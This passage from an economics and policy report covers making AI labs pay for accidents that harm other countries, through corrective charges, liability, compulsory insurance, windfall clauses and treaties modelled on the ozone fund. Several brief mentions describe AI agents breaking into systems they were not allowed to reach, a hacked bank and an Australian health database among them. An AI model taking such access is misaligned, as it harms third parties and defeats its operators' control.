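A Pigouvian charge makes whoever causes harm pay an amount equal to that harm. The economist Arthur Pigou set out the idea in 1920. Faivre and Cen (2026) explain in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that the rate should match the extra harm from each additional unit of the activity. If a tonne of smoke does $10 of damage, the factory pays $10 a tonne, and it will cut its smoke wherever it can do so for less.

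A simple model applies this to AI accidents. A firm spends s on safety, and the probability of an accident is

p(s) = p0 × e^(−ks)

where p0 is the probability with no safety spending and k measures how fast spending reduces it. An accident does damage D. A share f of the damage falls abroad, and nobody makes the firm pay for that part. The firm chooses s to minimise its own costs:

s + (1 − f) × p(s) × D

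A firm that pays only for domestic damage keeps spending on safety until the last dollar saves one dollar in expected payments, which happens when p(s) = 1/(k × (1 − f) × D). A firm that had to pay for all the damage would continue until p(s) = 1/(k × D). That is the efficient level, because beyond it another dollar spent on safety prevents less than a dollar of expected damage. The first firm's accident probability is therefore 1/(1 − f) times the efficient level. If 80 per cent of the damage falls abroad, it is five times the efficient level.

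Suppose an accident would cause $10 billion of damage, its probability without any safety spending is 20 per cent, and every $69 million of spending halves that probability (k is then 0.01 per million dollars). The efficient amount to spend is $300 million, which lowers the probability to 1 per cent. The firm spends $139 million, which leaves the probability at 5 per cent. It spends $161 million less than the efficient amount, and expected damage is $400 million higher.

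A government could close this gap by charging the firm for the foreign damage after an accident, or for the expected foreign damage beforehand. The advance charge would be $400 million at the firm's old level of safety and $80 million at the efficient level, so the firm would spend the extra $161 million to reach that level. A fixed charge of $400 million would raise more money but would not change the firm's behaviour. But a charge that varies with risk requires someone to estimate the risk, and Faivre and Cen acknowledge that governments often cannot estimate such costs well.

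The lab's incentive to be careful does not depend on who receives the money. A $4 million penalty paid to California would encourage as much care as $4 million paid to the hacked bank. Deterrence is therefore a reason to make labs pay, but sending the money to exposed countries needs a separate justification.

The model's most important assumption is that the firm pays in full for harm at home. If American victims recover only half their losses, the firm pays for only 10 per cent of the total damage, and the accident probability is ten times the efficient level. But customers and investors may punish a lab for harm abroad even if no court does. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects market pressure to work better for accidents that hurt a firm's customers than for those that hurt strangers. The hacked bank was not a customer, so on this view market pressure would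 be weaker in its case.

The model also assumes that the firm knows the odds, cares only about expected costs, and protects everyone equally through its safety spending. A lab that tests its safeguards mainly in English may protect Americans better than Kenyans, which would make the foreign risk worse than the model predicts. The factor of five depends on the curve chosen for p(s), but the firm spends too little on safety under any curve where more spending means fewer accidents.

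### Why a share of profit leaves safety spending unchanged

Suppose the firm earns revenue R and has to give away a share t of its profit. If it can deduct both safety spending and damages, it keeps

(1 − t) × [R − s − (1 − f) × p(s) × D]

The level of safety that maximises the amount in brackets also maximises 80 per cent of it. With t at 20 per cent, an extra dollar of safety costs the firm only 80 cents, but a dollar of avoided damages is also worth only 80 cents to it, so it still spends $139 million on safety. Faivre and Cen likewise say that taxes on excess or windfall profits are usually not corrective.

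Under a profit-sharing scheme, the effect on safety depends on which costs the firm can deduct. If it could deduct damages but not safety spending, it would cut safety until the accident probability reached 6.25 per cent. If it could deduct safety spending but not damages, the probability would fall to 4 per cent. Negotiators who want such a scheme to improve safety at all should therefore refuse deductions for damages.

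A levy on AI use can reduce harm by making people use less AI. But careful and careless labs pay the same rate, and the levy discourages using AI to teach mathematics as much as using it to write scam messages.

### When the damage exceeds what a firm can pay

A firm cannot lose more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability as if it cost $30,000. In the example above, a lab with $2 billion in assets would choose a 5 per cent accident probability even if every victim in the world could sue it for the full loss.

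Shavell found that this problem is worse under strict liability than under a rule that makes only careless firms pay. A lab with $4 billion that must pay whatever precautions it took would spend $208 million on precautions and accept a 2.5 per cent chance of an accident, for a total expected cost of $308 million. If it could escape liability by spending the efficient $300 million, it would do so, and the chance of an accident would fall to 1 per cent. But the court would have to know what proper care costs, and victims would receive nothing when a careful lab had an accident.

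Compulsory insurance is another remedy, with good evidence from oil and gas drilling. A 2001 Texas law made drillers insure against damage beyond their own assets, and insurers based premiums partly on each driller's safety record, according to the American Economic Association. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms' environmental record improved substantially and their production fell. Most of that production moved to larger firms with better records.

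Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concludes that compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to reduce risk if the insurer cannot see how careful its customer is. An AI insurer would therefore need to inspect test environments and incident records before setting a premium. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, favours compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks, provided by a specialised insurer that the major developers would ideally own together.

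Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance for one company at about $20 billion. In 2025 a bill of that size could plausibly have bankrupted several AI start-ups. Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, but the company has since taken in $17 billion in a single quarter. The leading labs can now pay for much larger accidents, but none could pay for a disaster costing trillions. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse.

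In *The limits of liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes charging labs for disasters they couldn't pay for by adding punitive damages in "near miss" cases, which are accidents a lab can pay for that come from the same kind of risk. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the lab could pay $100 billion of that, and there are 1,000 break-ins for every disaster. Covering the other $900 billion would take $900 million in punitive damages per break-in. The lab would then pay $904 million for a break-in that cost a bank $4 million, which few courts would accept. Labs might also eliminate the near misses without doing much about the disaster, a problem raised in a discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

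A common fund weakens incentives in a different way. If five labs split the bill for all foreign damage equally, each pays only a fifth of the foreign damage it causes. The table compares the arrangements for the $10 billion accident.

| Who pays for the 80% of damage abroad | Lab's safety spending | Accident probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $139m | 5% |
| The lab gives away 20% of profit, with full deductions | $139m | 5% |
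| Five labs split the bill equally | $197m | 2.8% |
| The lab pays whatever the precautions, but has only $4bn | $208m | 2.5% |
| The lab pays in full | $300m | 1% |

The fund could give labs a stronger incentive to prevent harm by charging those with bad safety records more, as the Texas insurers did with drillers. If taxpayers in developer countries paid instead, the labs would have no added incentive unless their governments recovered the money from them or regulated them more strictly to limit the payments.

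### Whether a windfall clause could slow a race

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) found that a windfall clause could greatly improve safety when firms are racing each other, although this reasoning suggests it would not help.

The analysis starts from an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each firm has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus its "enmity", a measure of how much it minds a rival winning. For a firm with an enmity of 0.5, a rival's safe victory is half as bad as a disaster.

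When firms know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second firm divided by enmity, capped at 1. A leader that is 0.2 ahead, with enmity of 0.5, chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

Under the clause, the winner donates part of the prize to good causes. Every firm, including the losers, values the donated money to some extent, so losing is less bad and firms have less reason to cut safety to win. Suppose firms value a donated dollar at 60 cents. If the winner pledges half the prize, its safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.64. If it pledges 71 per cent, the risk disappears, and the winner is better off than it would be without the clause.

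Bova and colleagues also examine firms that sign the clause before anyone knows who is ahead. In their main example, with two firms and enmity of 0.5, the average chance of disaster without a clause is about 23 per cent. Pledging the whole prize removes that risk, and both firms gain as long as a donated dollar is worth at least about 60 cents to them. Firms become more willing to sign as the race gets more dangerous, for example when more firms enter or their capabilities are closer. Learning who is ahead rarely makes a firm want to leave, though the leader would often like to pledge less. A leader so far in front that it would be fully safe anyway does want to leave, because the clause only costs it money.

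These results depend heavily on the assumptions that there is one winner, that the promise is enforceable, and that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, which means a single lab could block it. The pledges are also much larger than under the clause O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, which takes about 18 per cent of profit even when a firm earns a tenth of gross world product. At that rate, the leader in the example would raise its safety level only from 0.4 to 0.45.

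The effect also disappears if firms place no value on the donations. Losing is then as bad relative to winning as it would be without the clause, which affects safety no more than an ordinary profit share would. Labs that would happily fund medical research but resent compensating foreign call centres would therefore have less reason to sign a clause that paid exposed countries. Winning would also become more attractive if the winner's chief executive could choose the causes. In a 2023 post listed on EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* page, Larks warned that such a clause could worsen the race.

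The race model covers only disasters that ruin every firm in the race. An accident that hurt only Barbados would leave the firms' prize intact, so the model gives no reason to expect a windfall clause to prevent it.

### Higher prices and slower access

Firms often pass taxes on to their customers. When France taxed digital services, Amazon raised its sellers' fees and expected consumers to pay more too (Tax Notes). Google and Amazon added charges in Britain, but eBay did not (IT Pro, *How tech firms are responding to the UK's Digital Services Tax*). Google's surcharges on advertising in France and Italy will rise to 3 per cent in January 2027 (Jarboe 2026, *Google Ads Surcharges Rise To 3% In France And Italy*). Muddasani and Langenmayr estimate that Amazon passed on roughly half of the tax (*Digital Services Taxes and Their Incidence*).

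Suppose an exposed country spends $500 million a year on AI, and a worldwide 3 per cent levy on AI spending pays for a compensation fund. If firms pass half of the levy on to customers, the country's users pay an extra $7.5 million a year. The country gains only if the fund pays it more than that on average.

Faivre and Cen reply that corrective taxes often work by raising prices, which reduces demand for the harmful activity. This is a good answer when the buyer's use causes the harm, but a Kenyan clinic would also pay more for a health chatbot that it uses harmlessly. Exempting sales in exposed countries would protect the clinic. Taking a share of profit would too, at least in theory, since the price that maximises a firm's profit also maximises 80 per cent of it. The firm would therefore have little reason to raise its prices, but for the same reason a profit share would not encourage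 it to make its products safer.

Liability can delay useful products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider that sells to competing businesses. In this model, higher fines for accidents increase spending on safety but lower profits, which could slow adoption, and very strict safety rules could drive the provider out of the market. The model covers everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes.

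Exposed countries could lose a lot if having to pay for harms leads developers to delay useful products. A lab that has to pay for the mistakes of a $5 AI tutor, but earns nothing from the wider benefits of better-educated children, may release it too late or not at all. Subsidies for safety work would avoid this, and in Tsoy's model they raise both safety and profits, but someone has to fund them.

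Labs can easily leave small markets. If a lab makes $400,000 a year in Barbados and expects $500,000 a year in claims from customers there, it will stop selling there. But leaving would not protect it from a claim by a hacked bank that was never its customer. A scheme that charges labs for harm to non-customers, regardless of where the labs sell, gives them little reason to withdraw. A greater danger, which Weil raises, is that developers move to countries with weak liability rules, where foreign victims may struggle to enforce a judgment.

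### Hidden incidents

A lab that has to pay for the incidents it admits to has a reason to keep quiet. If OpenAI had expected a large bill for the Hugging Face break-in, it might have searched its own records less carefully.

If the bank's loss is $4 million and there is a 10 per cent chance that anyone will trace a hidden break-in, the lab would expect to pay less by hiding it unless the penalty for concealment exceeds $40 million. Regulators could set a much higher penalty and charge labs that report promptly only for the damage. They could also reward employees who report a cover-up and require labs to store logs with an outside body. Weil's $900 million in punitive damages would make these measures more necessary, because the lab would have far more to gain by hiding a break-in.

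### How payments could change recipients

Moral hazard means that people have less incentive to prevent a loss when somebody else will bear it. Suppose the Barbadian bank has a 5 per cent chance each year of a break-in costing $4 million, and backups costing $100,000 a year would reduce that loss to $1 million. The backups save $150,000 a year on average, so the bank should buy them. If a fund pays 80 per cent of any loss, they save the bank only $30,000 a year, and it probably won't buy them.

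Insurers keep customers careful by leaving them with part of the loss or by requiring precautions. Requiring precautions suits compensation better. The bank in the example would buy backups only if it had to bear at least two-thirds of any loss, which is too much to ask of a victim that did nothing wrong. But a fund can reasonably require the bank to keep backups. If the bank doesn't, the lab should still pay for the full damage, and the fund could spend the money it withholds from the bank on incident response teams.

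Governments might also do less to prevent harm. Tran warns that state-backed compensation for AI harm could lead to moral hazard and even a "race to the bottom" in regulation. For example, a minister who expects a fund to cover the damage may approve a risky health chatbot to attract investment. Giving governments a share of AI profits could have a similar effect, because they would lose money when strict rules made AI firms less profitable.

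The objection that compensation makes recipients careless is weaker for harms they cannot prevent. Barbados, for example, has no influence over whether a Californian lab isolates its test agents. Most governments would also not want a ruined election even if a fund paid for the rerun. Disaster cover shows how to limit the problem. Jamaica's payments after Hurricane Melissa depended on the storm rather than the damage and covered only a small part of the loss, so the country still had nearly every reason to build strong houses.

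Payments for lost exports are more troublesome because they can leave a government worse off when exports recover. Under the illustrative fund that pays half of any fall beyond 10 per cent, $100 million of new service exports would reduce the country's payment by $50 million. If the treasury collects 15 per cent of those exports in tax, it gains only $15 million, so it is $35 million worse off even though the country as a whole is better off. The fund could avoid this by fixing the whole schedule of payments after the first bad year, so that a country keeps the money even if its exports recover.

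The way a scheme pays workers can also affect how they and their governments behave. Wage insurance encourages people to return to work because they receive it only after taking a new job. Money for income support may replace what governments would have spent anyway, as some of the European Union's adjustment fund did. A fund for exposed countries could ask for evidence that retraining budgets had grown, though a government can always claim that it would otherwise have cut them.

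Claimants will also choose the numbers that bring them the largest payments. The Philippine outsourcing association had to cut its 2022 targets, and if compensation had depended on them, it would have had a reason to set the original targets higher. An AI fund could limit this by having auditors examine large claims and by checking service exports against what clients abroad report paying, though those figures are less reliable than the import records STABEX used.

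Regular payments can become hard to give up. In the earlier example, a country with a GDP of $100 billion receives $800 million after a collapse in service exports. If its government raises $20 billion a year in revenue, the payment equals 4 per cent of its budget. Ministers might hire teachers with the money and then have to dismiss them when the payments end four years later. Announcing the end date at the start and restricting the money to temporary costs, such as retraining, would reduce this risk. Payments for a single hacked bank carry little of this risk, because no government can plan its budget around them.

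## What could bring the paying countries to agree

Nobody can force the United States or China to compensate exposed countries, and each has a reason to refuse even a scheme that would benefit both. Suppose every $1 billion in a fund brings each of them $700 million worth of extra safety and stability. If each pays $2 billion, each gets $2.8 billion in benefits and comes out $800 million ahead. If only the United States pays, it loses $600 million and China gains $1.4 billion without paying. Each is better off not paying, whatever the other does. Rivalry makes this worse, because American labs can't spend the money they pay into a fund on staying ahead of Chinese labs.

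Rich countries faced a similar problem over the ozone layer, and they did pay.

### Why rich countries paid to protect the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to cut their use of CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. China and India stayed out at first and wanted rich countries to pay for the switch to other chemicals. Their growing use of CFCs could have cancelled out everyone else's cuts. In May 1990 the US government opposed a new fund for these payments, partly because it feared a precedent for climate change. It dropped its opposition within weeks, and the amended treaty says that the fund does not prejudge arrangements for other environmental problems.

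The Multilateral Fund started with a three-year budget of $160 million, which would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. Rich countries pay according to the scale that sets their UN dues. The fund's budgets since 1991 total more than $5 billion, including $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Rich and developing countries have seven seats each on its committee, and a contested decision needs a majority of each group.

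The fund pays the extra cost of giving up the chemicals. In 1999, for example, it agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end their CFC production. The world has since phased out about 99 per cent of the substances the protocol controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

None of this money was compensation for harm. Australia pays into the fund even though thinning ozone was a particular worry there. China has received a large share of the money because China could have made the agreement fail.

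The United States also had an unusually strong interest in the treaty. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion. It put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if the other members acted too. Other countries' cuts were worth some $2.2 trillion to Americans, so paying about a quarter of a $240 million fund made sense even if the fund secured only a small part of those cuts.

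Few companies had to change under the Montreal Protocol. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and it could profit from selling the replacements. Member countries also stopped importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, so countries that stayed out lost those sales.

| What helped the ozone deal | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|
| Rich countries gained by acting, even alone | Yes for secure testing, which also protects Americans. Doubtful for payments to other countries |
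| Few producers | Yes for frontier models, but anyone can copy an open-weight one |
| Substitutes | A lab can replace careless testing with careful testing. Nothing replaces cheap labour-saving AI, because the saving is what customers want |
| A trade ban on outsiders | Governments can restrict chips, but the United States, which controls many of them, is one of the countries that would have to pay |
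| Recipients who could wreck the deal | A few countries that might build frontier AI. Barbados is not one of them |

AI harms most resemble the ozone case when they come from break-ins and other accidents, because there are few labs and better precautions exist. A deal that covered lost jobs would have to pay people for the effects of a product working as intended, and the ozone treaty offers no model for that.

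### Benefits in return for safety rules

Exposed countries could offer to follow AI safety rules in exchange for a share of the benefits. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the United States could use such trades to build a coalition for safe AI, or to persuade competitors to stop risky projects so that its own developers have time for safety work. Allies might get monitored access to unreleased models and in return stop dangerous systems from spreading.

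The essay distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing, which changes the balance of power between giver and recipient. A country will not give up its own frontier programme for cheap subscriptions. China, for example, might fear that the United States would break its promise after winning the race, so it would want technology or a say over the most advanced models.

The 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was based on a similar trade. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them in exchange for a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology. Nearly every country joined, but military alliances and pressure from the superpowers probably mattered more than the technology did. The International Atomic Energy Agency seeks only about $100 million a year for the fund it uses to help countries use that technology.

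A safety bargain pays countries for what they give up, regardless of how much AI has harmed them. Barbados has no frontier AI programme to abandon. It could inspect data centres or enforce rules against misuse, but a country that develops frontier AI would pay little for that. The Philippines could lose hundreds of thousands of jobs to AI and still have nothing to offer that the United States needed to pay for.

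In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) propose a treaty on AI's benefits, risks and decision-making, with separate protocols for particular problems. They expect promises to share the gains to be easier to get before the gains arrive, which is also the idea behind the windfall clause, but they would still put the safety protocol first. That order makes sense if catastrophe is close. But exposed countries would lose much of their bargaining power if they signed the safety protocol before benefits were agreed.

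Money already in a fund is safer than a promise of future profits. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests making promises more credible by carrying them out in stages, or by having countries place valuable assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if they break the deal. According to the essay, even these methods might fail if one country became so powerful that it could break its promises with few consequences.

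### What the United States and China offer

The US government rejects UN control of AI. Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The government is more open to non-binding texts. Brookings notes that the United States joined 91 countries and organisations in signing the Delhi AI summit's declaration in February, though Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the same summit.

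At the Delhi summit, Kratsios offered a Peace Corps-style programme of volunteer technical experts, and financing through the World Bank and two American agencies, according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026*. The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pax Silica's first call for funding is expected to lead to three agreements of $1 million to $50 million each, or $150 million at most. The money is for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a trial in Panama.

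China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries agreed to establish in Shanghai in July. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that it had 38 founding members by November, when China became the first to approve the agreement. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source AI, and does not include a fund among them.

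China made its more concrete offers separately. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Shared among about 130 developing countries, the training places come to roughly eight per country per year.

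Experts at a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments. They noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and that China had done more for other countries by releasing open-weight models.

Competition has at least given countries a choice, and Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. But the two powers are competing for customers, minerals and diplomatic support, so they have most reason to court countries that can supply these. So far the rivalry has brought countries training and technology, but no payments for harm.

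### Markets, minerals and fear of disorder

Governments have sometimes made American technology firms pay by threatening their access to a market. In 2021 Australia passed a law that could force Google and Facebook to pay news publishers. Facebook blocked news there for about a week, but both companies then signed deals worth an estimated A$200 million a year. After Canada passed a similar law in 2023, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, while Facebook's owner, Meta, blocked news instead. Australia and Canada are rich countries with tens of millions of people, so a small island might not be able to get similar payments.

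India has a better chance of getting the paying countries to agree. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) describes India as OpenAI's second-largest market and suggests that it could demand better terms for developing countries as a group. But at the Delhi summit, India signed the Pax Silica declaration and a separate AI partnership with the United States. Large countries may use their bargaining power mainly for themselves.

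Minerals can also give a country leverage. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines more than 70 per cent of the world's cobalt, and the price more than doubled in 2025 after it restricted exports. Its prime minister brought up cobalt at the UN in September while supporting a fund for AI capacity, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. But most cobalt goes into batteries, which manufacturers can make without it. China got tariff cuts from the United States in 2025 after restricting exports of rare earths. The restrictions worked because these metals are hard to replace and China refines most of the world's supply. Few exposed countries control a material to that extent.

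A country with cheap electricity could charge companies for hosting data centres. A company can easily choose another country before construction starts, but it cannot move the building afterwards. The government could then demand more, and investors know this, so they will want guarantees in advance.

Rich countries also pay when they fear trouble abroad will reach them. In 2016 the European Union agreed to provide €6 billion for refugees in Turkey, after more than a million people crossed the Mediterranean the year before. Turkey could stop many of the boats, so Europe had a reason to pay. Mass unemployment caused by AI might lead to similar deals, but the money would go to countries near rich ones or on migration routes, and it would arrive only once the damage was severe.

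Fear of AI accidents may be more useful, since accidents can hit rich countries too. In September the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Australia builds no frontier AI, so it would be on the same side as Barbados in a negotiation about break-ins. The center also mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, so the two rivals can agree when both feel threatened.

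### Where Europe, the labs and developing countries stand

The European Union is hard to classify because it has some AI developers but imports much of its frontier AI. At the UN dialogue in July, its representative called for independent scientific evidence and warned against a race to the bottom in regulation, according to Tanner and colleagues. The EU has also joined Pax Silica. It could be a valuable ally for exposed countries that want stricter rules, though its resistance to required payments in the climate fund suggests that it would want payments to any AI fund to be voluntary.

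The leading labs are more willing to accept international rules than their government is, as the appeal to the UN by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic showed. In July Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed a US-led forum that would make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). His proposal is a form of the safety bargain in which the reward is access to AI.

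Developing countries have no common position on compensation. In the consultations before the UN dialogue, governments were the only group to rank building AI capacity first, while most others ranked safety first. Bangladesh has asked for technology transfer and affordable access. Nigeria's vice president said his country would not surrender its technological future "to paranoia". Argentina's president has promised limited liability for companies that operate AI agents, nearly the opposite of what Mottley endorsed. A lab that dislikes one country's liability rules can point to another that offers to waive them.

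### Whether help from the great powers deepens dependence

Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that benefit sharing led by the United States and China will probably concentrate power further. Donors decide what to share and can use it to reward loyalty, as they do with foreign aid. They point out that in global health, poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research but have often missed out on the resulting products.

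An incident in June 2026 supports their concern. The US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Afterwards, many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

Chinese open-weight models avoid that danger, but they can create dependence too. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes their popularity as an opportunity for China to make the world depend on its technology. If China stopped releasing new models, a country could keep using the copies it had downloaded, but they would gradually become outdated.

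Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, replies in the same forum that most countries have no frontier labs, and that China's promise to protect them from exclusion probably matters more to them than to critics in Washington. She adds that refusing help from both powers may leave a country with worse AI, or with higher prices for the same foreign products, and does not make it independent.

The reply is a good reason to accept help, but not whatever terms come with it. A country can reduce its dependence by using more than one supplier and keeping an open-weight model as a backup.

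### What a small state can do alone

Barbados can set conditions when its government buys AI. A contract could require the lab to keep logs, report break-ins within a day, carry insurance and accept the judgments of Barbadian courts. It could also require the lab to pay local victims who are not customers, such as the hacked bank. But this works only if the lab wants the contract enough to accept these terms, and the contract would not bind other labs.

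Several countries could set the same conditions together. Suppose a lab makes $400,000 a year in Barbados, and the reporting system that the contract requires would cost $5 million a year to run, however many countries use it. The lab would rather leave than pay that for Barbados alone. If 13 similar countries asked for the same system, the lab would make $5.2 million a year from them and have a reason to stay. Small states in the eastern Caribbean have bought medicines jointly since the 1980s to get lower prices, so the idea is familiar there.

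Thirteen small countries could not finance a global compensation fund or make a superpower join one. They would need members whose markets the labs need, such as the European Union or India, and a rule that penalized staying out, like the ozone treaty's. For example, members could let only labs that paid into the fund sell in their markets. Such a rule would apply to American and Chinese labs even if their governments refused to take part, but it would risk American retaliation, as digital taxes do.

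A coalition would also have to stop members from leaving for better offers. If each of 50 countries could expect $10 million a year from a fund, a lab could offer a few of the largest countries $20 million each in computing power to drop their demands. The remaining members would have a smaller market and less to bargain with. Members could make such deals harder by agreeing not to accept any separate offer until the fund had its money, though a government facing an election might find one hard to refuse.
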